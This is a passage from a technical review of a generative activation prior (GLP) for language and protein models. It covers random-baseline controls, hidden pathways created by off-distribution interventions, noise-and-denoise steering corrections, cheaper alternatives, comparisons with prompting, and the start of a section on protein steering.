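| Llama 1B | 2,048 | 0.77 | 196,608 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.77 | 98,304 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| ESM-2, small | 320 | 0.833 | 30,720 | 0.91 | 0.903 |
| ESM-2, large | 1,280 | 0.872 | 122,880 | 0.93 | 0.932 |

GLP is clearly above the estimate only on Llama 8B. The estimates are probably a point or two too high, because tasks with scores already close to 1 have little room to improve and real activations are not normally distributed. For the proteins, however, Hinjos and Urcelay let each concept use any of three noise levels (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), which triples GLP's candidates, and the table does not account for this. The calculation shows that the published scores cannot rule out random units matching GLP, though it does not show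 that they would. Anyone with the activations could check this in an afternoon by multiplying them by a random matrix.

The SAE's low scores are consistent with this explanation. The SAE has many features, but each is zero most of the time, so they do not behave like random directions.

GLP has far more weights than the SAEs, so a second useful control would be a network of GLP's size and shape trained for a different goal, such as copying clean activations or predicting those of the next layer. If this network did as well as GLP, size and nonlinearity would explain the result, and learning the distribution of activations would not be necessary. Neither paper includes this control either.

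Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs yield interpretable-looking features even when the transformer they analyse has random weights, which is a reason to take random baselines seriously.

### The structure of the text and the network's own variables

A trained GLP could pass both controls and still reveal more about the text than about the host. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, raises this objection to any method that studies activations without looking at what the network does with them. It argues that such methods tend to find "features of the activations" when researchers want "features of the model", the variables that the network uses in its computation.

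The simplest example is a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$. In the data, the points $(x, y)$ always lie on a complicated curve, but the network does not use this relationship. Its activations will still trace the curve, because they are computed from the inputs. A researcher who studies the activations will find the curve and may well think it important.

In another example, a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours four features, one per combination, because only one is then active at a time, while separate features for colour and shape would need two active at once. The activations alone are not enough to determine which description the network uses.

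In the third example, a layer of ten neurons computes an approximation to $x^2$, and the next layer uses only the one combination of the ten that gives the answer. The other nine directions are by-products of the computation. Nothing in how PCA or an SAE works favors the direction the next layer uses.

The post is about PCA, SAEs and similar methods, but the first example is, if anything, worse for a generative prior. PCA would miss most of a complicated curve, while a good diffusion model is trained to learn such structure, whether or not the host uses it. The probing tasks cannot expose this problem, because people labeled the texts, and those labels don't measure what the host computes. An activation may reveal an athlete's sport simply because names carry that information. The host's own neurons score lower than meta-neurons but have an advantage here, because they are at least known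 to be steps in the host's computation.

Several readers replied that the title goes too far. One said researchers can change a feature and check whether the output changes as expected, which would expose a curve the network ignores. The objection is that nobody knows exactly what the right output would be, so the test may not distinguish the network's real variable from a direction close to it. Others suggested weighting features by their effect on the output during training. Apollo's researchers also favour this, but they think anyone who suggests it has conceded their point, because the method then uses more than the activations.

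Another reply was that a description in human terms is valuable even if the network divides things up differently. Learning that a network represents red squares is informative whether the network stores them as one variable or two. The researchers answered that the raw neurons also contain everything in some combination, and the whole task is to find the right one. They agreed that theirs is "not a knockdown argument".

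The objection matters if the goal is to explain why the host gave a particular answer, but a feature of the text is good enough for a monitor that only has to detect what the text is about.

### Causal tests of meta-neurons

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Hinjos and Urcelay test whether changing a meta-neuron changes what the host does. Hinjos and Urcelay describe their probing as correlational and leave such experiments to future work. For example, they mention holding a meta-neuron at a chosen value while GLP removes noise, which should produce an activation that has more of the concept and still looks natural.

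A researcher could test the baseball unit by raising its value while Llama reads a basketball player's name, putting the resulting activation back into Llama, and asking it which sport the person plays. If the answer changed to baseball, and equally large changes to other meta-neurons did not have this effect, the unit would be tied to something that Llama uses. If the answer stayed the same, the unit might reflect something that Llama doesn't use, like the curve that the two-input network ignores.

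A successful result would still need careful interpretation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing an activation along a chosen set of directions can have the intended effect on a model's behaviour while giving a false picture of how the model normally produces it. Changing a meta-neuron also alters the activation through all the later blocks of GLP, so the edit may introduce other things that usually accompany baseball in web text, and any of them could be responsible for the changed answer.

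## Evidence from small networks: when an off-distribution edit misleads

Researchers can learn about the host by editing an activation and watching the output only if the host processes the edited activation in its usual way. An edit that leaves the natural distribution may change the output as the researcher predicted, but through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in networks small enough to work through by hand. Its examples are a reason to keep edits within the natural distribution even when the edited model still writes fluent text.

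### How common edits leave the distribution

Activation patching copies part of an activation from one input into the activation from another. Suppose a network's natural activations have two entries and fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. If a researcher takes the first entry from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, the result is $(r, r)$. Both original points lie on the edge of the disc, but the new one lies outside it, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre.

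Grant and colleagues prove that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes that always contain the result of such a swap. A box allows every combination of its coordinates' values, whereas a disc excludes some, much as a person's height limits their plausible weight. For any convex shape other than such a box, the proof guarantees only that some swaps land outside it. With two points chosen uniformly at random from a disc, this happens about 9% of the time.

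They also measured three kinds of edit in language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The first adds the difference between two average activations, as in steering. The second replaces an activation with its SAE reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions to swap:

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here $R$ is a learned invertible matrix, and $D$ selects a few entries of the transformed activation to take from the source input. The rest come from the target input. Training adjusts $R$ until the host gives the answer expected if a single variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, had taken its value from the source.

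Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. Unlike the Fréchet distance, it reflects differences beyond means and covariances. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than a second set of natural activations was. They point out that conclusions drawn with these methods may still be correct, because the effect of this difference depends on how later layers process it.

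### A network with four inputs

The main example feeds an activation of four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, to three hidden units. ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The network adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the sum is positive and "class B" if it is zero. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows of the table add this difference to the class B activations.

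| Activation | Four numbers | Hidden units | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, first, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

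Both edits flip the answer to A. The first works entirely through $u_3$, which is zero for all four natural activations. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway. The second edit works through $u_1$, which also responds to a natural class A activation. A researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that the first edit had reproduced whatever normally makes the network answer A. Measuring the strength of the response would not reveal the mistake either, because the hidden pathway produces the larger sum.

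Grant and colleagues then project the edited activation onto the natural class A activations by moving it to the nearest point on the line segment between them, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three hidden units are zero there, so the answer returns to B. They take this as confirmation that the flip depended on leaving the distribution.

However, losing the flip under projection does not show that an edit used a hidden pathway. The second edited activation never used $u_3$, but it projects to the same point and also loses its flip. That point is the average of two class A activations, yet the network assigns it to class B. Like the centre of the weekday circle, it lies between natural activations but is not one itself. The direct evidence of a hidden pathway is that $u_3$ is active after the first edit and never otherwise.

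Suppose a prior had learned the four natural activations exactly and treated them as equally common. With a small amount of noise and an ideal denoiser, the noise-and-denoise correction that Luo and colleagues use in steering would then move an edited activation to one of those four, rather than stop at the average. The first edited activation is equally far from both class A activations and from the class B activation it started as. The correction would turn it into a natural class A activation three times in four, and back into the original class B activation otherwise. The second edited activation is equally far from all four, and it would end up in class A about 58% of the time. The hidden unit would stay silent in every case, but the correction would often undo the edit.

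### Harmless and dormant changes

An off-distribution edit is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. In the four-input network, adding any multiple of (2, 0, 5, −3) to an activation leaves all three hidden units unchanged, because each unit's weighted sum of that vector is zero. A distance measure would flag a large multiple as very unusual, even though the answer stays the same. Grant and colleagues describe another harmless case, in which later layers use only the sign of a quantity, so an edit can give it an unusual size without affecting the output. Exact cancellation is harder to find in a transformer because each layer rescales the whole vector before using it, so a large addition in any direction shrinks the rest.

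How much an off-distribution edit misleads also depends on what the researcher claims. An edit that does not change the final output can still change an intermediate layer, which matters to someone explaining that layer. Someone who only wants to steer a model may not care which pathway produces the effect. A researcher may even make an off-distribution edit deliberately, to check that changes along a direction really do not affect the host network.

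Even then, an edit that is harmless in one context can change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant change. They extend the network with a number $c$ that comes from the context and a third possible answer, C. The scores are now

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + c - 1$$

and the network gives the answer with the highest score, or the earlier letter in a tie. For the first edited activation, $u_3$ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores $c - 0.5$. The answer is A, as intended, until $c$ exceeds 0.75, when it becomes C. Without the edit, $u_3$ is zero and C cannot win unless $c$ exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the edit only at low values of $c$ would never see the problem. No one can test every context of a language model, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying edits in varied contexts and reporting how far they move activations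 from the natural distribution.

### Edits trained to produce the right answer

Methods such as DAS search for an edit that gives the expected answer, and an edit can score just as well by using a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives a simple example. A network turns an input $x$ into the three numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The output ignores the first number, and the second is always 0. Swapping the activation's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ between inputs 1 and 3 changes the activation for 1 from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes 3. The edit appears to show where the network stores $x$, but it works by using the variation in the first number to change the second.

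The same paper reports a similar case in GPT-2. The test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the correct next word is "Mary". Swapping activations only along a direction that DAS found in one feedforward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average. Swapping all the layer's hidden activations increased the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

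Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that reasonable explanations can also meet Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion, and that the practical cases result from how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their edits. The three-number example is indeed ambiguous, because a suitable rotation of the activation space makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries $x$. Telling normal pathways from hidden ones in a real network therefore requires some independent knowledge of how its parts work.

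The training objective can also exaggerate an edit's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare learned edits with copying the entire activation, which involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median DAS score is two to three times that of copying the whole activation. In their own experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of rewarding larger effects. A large effect from a trained edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit has isolated the host's own variable.

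### Pulling edits towards natural activations

Grant and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. For each edit, they average natural activations from inputs where the variables already have the values that the edit should produce. If $\bar h$ is this average and $\hat h$ the edited activation, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - \bar h\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, \bar h)$$

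where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. On a 7-billion-weight language model, a small amount of this penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering the accuracy of the edits.

One experiment tested a version of the penalty restricted to the relevant directions, using artificial data with ten classes. Two dimensions determined the class and sixteen contained only noise. When DAS was trained only on the right answers, the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations along the two relevant dimensions was 0.032. Training only on the penalty reduced it to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.7% when training on the right answers and 99.9% when training on the penalty.

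Smaller distances were also associated with better transfer. The researchers trained DAS on four closely spaced classes and tested it on four widely spaced ones, and vice versa. Across 30 runs, distance during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes, and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of distance. The runs used three different training losses, so other differences between the losses may explain some of this relationship.

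The artificial data also suit the penalty, because each class is a single cluster whose average is a typical member. In the four-input network, the penalty would pull edits towards the average class A activation, which the network assigns to class B. A learned prior could avoid this by favouring individual natural activations, but it would also need a way to specify the intended class.

Grant and colleagues concede that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways without ruling them out. In their network, for example, the input to $u_3$ is exactly zero for both natural class A activations, so lowering $h_4$ from 0 to −0.01 is enough to switch $u_3$ on. Its contribution is then tiny, but a later layer could amplify it.

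### Consequences for a learned prior

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. A model accepts only finitely many prompts up to its maximum length, so its natural activations are separate points in a continuous space, and a steered activation has essentially no chance of landing on one. The same is presumably true of activations from a diffusion model. No prior can therefore require an edited activation to match a natural one exactly. Naturalness has to be a matter of degree, and even a high degree may not be enough.

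Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could activate when an edit pushed a later layer outside its normal range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

Distance at the edited layer did not reliably identify edits that worked through the wrong mechanism. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation identified these edits with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46. They were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were, perhaps because a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the answer. A distance based on a single Gaussian was inconsistent, with AUCs from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks. Liu and Chen group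 Luo and colleagues' diffusion model with these methods, which evaluate an activation only at the edited layer, but they did not test it. A better density model might help, but a prior over one layer's activations contains no information about how later layers will respond.

A test that restricted every later neuron to its natural range and measured how much the decision weakened worked much better. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. A learned prior models the joint distribution, which is meant to detect unusual combinations, so it might be more useful on the later layers, after the edit, than at the edited layer alone. Liu and Chen tried a simpler version on GPT-2, penalising DAS for activity outside the natural PCA subspace of later layers.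 On the pronoun task, the share of DAS's successes that relied mainly on easily visible planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while its success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

Unlike scoring an activation, correcting it perfectly would switch off any hidden pathway, because such pathways are by definition inactive on natural activations. But GLP handles each token separately, so a corrected activation may still not fit those of the surrounding tokens. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) finds a related problem in activation patching. The measured effect of one component also depends on the state of the others, and this interaction grows with the distance between the original and patched activations.

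These examples show that hidden pathways can mislead, but not how often. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their natural range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement. When they prevented DAS from using its usual direction and the leading one or four principal components, about 30% of the successes relied on such neurons. However, when planted pathways kept each neuron within its natural range, the same check caught at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes, so it could have missed most natural cases of that kind.

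## Evidence from steering language models

Luo and colleagues use GLP mainly to repair activations after strong steering. Grant and colleagues checked their small networks for hidden pathways unit by unit, but a full-sized language model is too complex for that, so the evidence is the text it generates.

### The noise-and-denoise correction

Luo and colleagues apply the correction at one layer while the host generates text:

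1. Add the steering direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activation.
2. Standardise the result, as in GLP's training.
3. Mix it with an equal amount of Gaussian noise ($t = 0.5$).
4. Run GLP from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0$ in 20 steps to remove the noise.
5. Undo the standardisation and pass the result to the host's next layer.

This steering method is adapted from SDEdit, an image-editing method that Chenlin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. A user might paint a few flat strokes for a lake and a mountain, add noise, and let an image diffusion model remove it. The noise hides the brushwork but preserves the layout, so the model produces a realistic picture with the lake and mountain in the same places. In steering, the edited activation takes the place of the rough painting.

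More noise gives GLP more freedom to repair the activation, and less noise preserves more of the edit. For a single Gaussian prior, this trade-off has an exact formula. Suppose natural activations have variance $\lambda$ along some principal component, where 1 is the average over all components, and a researcher shifts an activation along it. With an ideal denoiser and many small steps, the share of the shift that survives is

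$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{t^2}{(1-t)^2\,\lambda}}}$$

| Variance along the component | Share left at $t=0.25$ | At $t=0.5$ | At $t=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 95% | 71% | 32% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 73% |

The correction removes most of a shift along components where real activations hardly vary, and little of a shift along components where they vary a lot. With a Gaussian prior, this is a softer version of projecting the edit onto the leading principal components. It would remove a concept that the host model represents with little variance, along with the damage. GLP isn't Gaussian, so the percentages it removes will differ, but its correction also raises the loss when applied to unedited activations, by 0.051 for Llama 8B in the reconstruction tests. The resulting drift is easier to examine in protein models.

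Strong steering may also push GLP beyond its training data. Luo and colleagues measure steering strength by $r$, the length of the added vector divided by the average length of an activation. A standardised Llama 8B activation has a length of about 64, spread over 4,096 dimensions, so it extends only about 1 unit along a typical direction. A steering vector with $r = 1$ is also about 64 units long, but all of that length lies along one direction. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, too little to hide the shift, so GLP has to denoise an input unlike those it was trained on. The mismatch is smaller if activations naturally vary a lot along the steering direction. Luo and colleagues do not report how typical the corrected activations are, so their evidence is the text that the host then generates.

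### Three steering experiments

They tested the correction on three kinds of steering, and ran the sentiment test on two hosts.

| Steering towards | Host | Outputs at each strength | How they scored the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 SAE features | Llama 8B | 2,500 | Language model, 0 to 2 |
| Three persona traits | Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 200 per trait | Language model, 0 to 100 |
| Positive sentiment | Llama 1B | 100 | Language model, 0 to 2 |
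| Positive or negative sentiment | Llama 8B | 1,000 | Sentiment classifier and text likelihood |

Each test varied the steering strength and plotted how clearly the text expressed the concept against how fluent it was. As steering gets stronger, the text expresses more of the concept but becomes less fluent. A repair that only weakened the edit would move the result along the same curve, so a useful repair has to give more of the concept at the same fluency. GLP did this for SAE features, all three persona traits, and sentiment.

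For the SAE test, Luo and colleagues picked 500 features at random and gave the host five instructions per feature from AlpacaEval, a collection of user requests. The judge compared each output with the feature's description on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Such steering can fail because the description is based on texts where the encoder activates the feature, while the edit uses the decoder's direction, which may not match the description. Because GLP helped, they reason that this mismatch can't explain every failure and that off-distribution edits must cause some of them.

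The persona test used directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from earlier work by Runjin Chen and colleagues. The host model answered 20 questions per trait, ten times each. The GLP had been trained only on the original Llama 8B, but it also improved steering in the instruction-tuned version.

In the sentiment test, the host model continued neutral openings from web text for 20 tokens. The steering vector was a difference between average activations. Given the opening "I'm still", Llama 8B with steering alone at $r = 1.2$ wrote about "creating a new website for my work". With the correction at $r = 1.6$, it wrote about reading a book and added, "It's a great book and I highly recommend it." Both settings had the same fluency score, so the correction allowed stronger steering without reducing fluency.

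The correction helped mainly when $r$ was at least 1, meaning the added vector was at least as long as the average activation. In this range, Luo and colleagues compared GLPs for Llama 1B with different sizes and amounts of training. Those trained with more compute scored higher on both concept and fluency. This suggests that the correction depends on what GLP has learned about activations, since a generic disturbance would not improve with training. Better denoisers may also do less damage of their own, which could explain part of the improvement.

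### What the scores leave out

The sentiment test on Llama 8B is a useful check on the others because it does not rely on a language model's judgement. However, it measures fluency by the probability Llama assigns to the text, and repetitive text is very predictable. One uncorrected output said that the government planned to build a new "1,000,000,000" and kept adding zeros. After a few groups of zeros, another group is almost certain, so this text scores as fluent. The test therefore probably overstates the fluency of uncorrected steering, and GLP's real advantage may be larger than measured. The corrected output, which announced a 1,000 km railway line, is much better written but not noticeably positive.

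None of the tests measures whether the output is relevant to the prompt. Luo and colleagues report only concept and fluency, using the 0-to-2 scale from AxBench, a steering benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. AxBench also scores whether the text follows the instruction. Leaving out that score matters because the noise in step 3 destroys some of the information about the context. In one example, Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B towards a feature for proper nouns and dates while asking it to solve a cubic equation. The corrected output was a story about a "supercomputer equation" published in 1983, which suited the feature but did not solve anything. The uncorrected output, a long list of multiple-choice options, was no more helpful, and the original Llama 8B is not trained to follow instructions anyway. A relevance score on the instruction-tuned version would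 be more informative.

The published examples also come from settings where even the corrected text is poor. In the SAE examples, average fluency was 0.56 out of 2 without the correction and 0.65 with it. In the evil-persona examples, it was 34 out of 100 with or without the correction. Shi and colleagues, who test their text-conditioned model UniSteer on the same traits, count only outputs with a coherence score above 40. The correction therefore helps most where a user would probably reject the text anyway.

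The correction also takes a lot of computation. The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion weights and runs about 20 times for each corrected token, which takes roughly eight times as much arithmetic as the host model uses to process that token. This may be acceptable in an experiment, but would be hard to justify in a product if a repair that needed less computation worked as well.

### Cheaper repairs

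Luo and colleagues compare their correction only with no correction, and not with the obvious alternative of rescaling the steered activation to its original length. If the added vector has $r = 1.6$ and is at right angles to the activation, the sum is $\sqrt{1+1.6^2}$, or about 1.9, times as long as the original. Each layer normalises the vector, so rescaling doesn't change the input that the next attention step receives. But it gives later layers' additions to the residual stream more weight, because the vector they add to is shorter. The drawback is that rescaling shrinks the original content to 53% of its former size.

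*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines rescaling with two other safeguards: a limit on how far the activation can move along the steering direction and a penalty on repeated words. It reports a "consistent and sizeable benefit", though the repetition penalty may account for much of this.

Rescaling to the original length isn't always best. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six methods that treat length differently. Under strong steering, keeping the length fixed could greatly increase perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Allowing a modest increase in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. The paper suggests that when the length is fixed, a strong concept may leave less room for the context, as in the 53% example.

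Projection is the other repair that needs little computation. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) projects each steering vector onto the leading directions from a singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. The paper varies the number of directions from 4 to 256 to find the best compromise between expressing the trait and staying coherent. Each vector needs to be projected only once, so the method adds no computation during generation. This comparison is especially relevant for GLP because the Gaussian formula shows that a simple prior would already do something similar.

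A more targeted repair removes only a small part of the steering vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses second derivatives to find "sharp", or high-curvature, directions. They make up only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length, but they disrupt the text whether the researcher steers towards the behaviour or away from it. Removing them made the vector easier to control both ways. The sharp directions are no closer to the leading principal components than random directions are, so projecting onto those components would probably remove them too. GLP might help for the same reason, if natural activations vary little along the sharp directions. In that case, removing those directions alone could provide much of GLP's benefit without a model of the whole distribution.

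A literature search in December 2026 found no comparison of GLP with any of these repairs and no independent replication of its language-model results. It found only one reuse of the correction, in Hinjos and Urcelay's work on proteins. Shafran and colleagues show that a simpler density model, a mixture of factor analyzers, can also guide steering.

### Why strong steering degrades text

GLP's design assumes that strong steering harms the text because it takes activations off-distribution. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, develop this idea into a quantitative account. They separate a model's preference for a concept from its utility, which is its ability to write something coherent and suited to the task. For a prompt such as "Write a short review for this restaurant", they take one positive and one negative answer and measure the probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$ that the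 model assigns to them:

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1-(P_+ + P_-)}$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 (real reviews would have far smaller ones). Then preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference doubles to 2.2, but utility falls to −2.2, because most of the probability has moved to other text, including nonsense.

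The study measured preference and utility on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B while varying the steering strength. Preference rose linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The same pattern appeared when the study changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector, including with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights.

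Their explanation is "validity decay". They assume that natural activations lie near a manifold and that later layers become less able to process an activation as it moves away from that manifold. This lowers utility and eventually also limits preference, since a concept has less effect if later layers cannot process the activation properly. They model validity with a smooth curve that falls off slowly at large distances, and report that the resulting formulas fit the measurements closely.

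A close fit gives only limited support for the proposed cause, because the curves use steering strength instead of a measured distance from natural activations. Any damage that grows with strength could produce a similar curve, including damage from the sharp directions. GLP is a more direct test, since it changes the activation itself and the text improves. But it alters the activation's length, shrinks directions with little variance and may restore natural combinations of values. Comparing GLP with repairs that need less compute would help show which of these changes matters.

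*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists off-distribution activations as one of several hypotheses for why steering fails. Others are that a straight line may poorly approximate how the model represents the concept, or that the right strength may vary from prompt to prompt. GLP cannot correct a direction that represents the wrong concept, and the published tests apply one strength at a time to all prompts.

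Concepts can also be entangled, so that steering one changes another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests entanglement, because the effect of a general disturbance would not depend on the direction in this way. A prior would not necessarily remove such side effects, because if two qualities usually occur together in text, an activation with both is typical.

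### SAE steering and prompting

Improving a steering method matters less in practice if a simple instruction works better. AxBench compared the two approaches in 2025 and found prompting much more effective than the alternatives, while SAEs did worse than several simple methods. A language model scores each output from 0 to 2 on concept, fluency and instruction following, and the benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Luo and colleagues use a more lenient measure when they compare GLPs, a plain average of concept and fluency, so gibberish full of the right concept can still score 1.

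Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAEs did badly partly because their features had poor labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features whose activity predicted a tag. They dropped features with little measured effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. With these features, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but did not match prompting. Because they kept only the best matches, the result shows that some features steer well, but not that every concept has such a feature.

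Luo and colleagues tested random SAE features with existing Neuronpedia descriptions, so poor descriptions may have lowered the concept scores both with and without GLP. Better descriptions and an activation prior address different problems, so a researcher could use both.

In a broader comparison, Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on the writing and on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The table gives some results for the smaller model on English prompts, as changes from the unsteered model's score on a scale from 0 to 2.

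| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, a trained vector whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Jin and colleagues' flow | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Prompting harms relevance and fluency less than any other method in the table. The weakest method in the table is the difference between averages, which Luo and colleagues improve with GLP in their sentiment tests. Even if GLP fully restored the fluency this method loses, the method's gain in concept score would be about a third of prompting's, although the correction might also allow stronger steering. The two SAE methods and a method that rotates activations without changing their length did even worse, improving the combined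 score by less than 0.1. Yang and colleagues used one strength per method for all concepts, which may have lowered the SAE methods' scores. They did not test GLP.

Prompting does not offer continuous control over strength, and it cannot show what a particular direction inside the model does. Researchers often run steering experiments to find this out, and for that purpose other ways of editing activations are a more relevant comparison than prompting.

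UniSteer, by Shi and colleagues, is the method most similar to GLP that has published steering results. It had the highest persona scores on all three host models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 77.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the next best method, but on Qwen2.5-7B it was only slightly ahead of simply adding a vector, at 81.8 to 80.7. These averages leave out incoherent answers, so a method isn't penalised for producing many of them. On ten AxBench concepts, UniSteer did better than the other methods on both Qwen models but worse than a separately trained edit on Llama 1B. The baselines included neither GLP nor a prompt asking for the trait, so it remains unclear how much a written description adds to an unconditional prior.

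## Evidence from steering protein models, where outputs can be checked

Hinjos and Urcelay test GLP's correction on ESM-2-8M, a protein model with 8 million weights. They calculate properties of each protein and predict whether it would fold, whereas most of the text experiments use a language model to grade the output. The correction makes steering much more effective, but the resulting proteins are predicted to fold poorly, and their activations are no more natural than those of proteins steered without it.

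### Calculated and predicted properties

Hinjos and Urcelay steer three properties. Hydrophobicity is the average of fixed scores for the protein's amino acids, which range from 4.5 for isoleucine, which strongly repels water, to −4.5 for arginine. Charge is the net electric charge at pH 7 divided by the chain's length, because ranking proteins by total charge would largely rank them by length. The instability index is a sum of weights for pairs of neighbouring amino acids. It only roughly predicts how stable a real protein is, but everyone who computes it gets the same number.

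In earlier work, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Protein Language Models*, introduced steering with differences between average activations to protein models. They used learned predictors of heat stability and solubility both to choose the example proteins and to score the results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, show that such scores can mislead. Under strong steering, a larger ESM-2 model produced a chain made only of glycine, the simplest amino acid. The solubility predictor rated this chain 99% likely to be soluble.

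Hinjos and Urcelay check folding with ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. They report its pTM score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how accurate the predicted overall shape is. A score above 0.5 indicates a confident prediction, according to *Folding the unfoldable 2*. ESMFold takes ESM-2's representation of the sequence as its input, as *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* explains, so this check is not fully independent of the host model. ESMFold is also less accurate when ESM-2 assigns a sequence low probability, according to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*. A low pTM may therefore partly reflect that the sequence is improbable under ESM-2.

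### Steering by repeated rewriting

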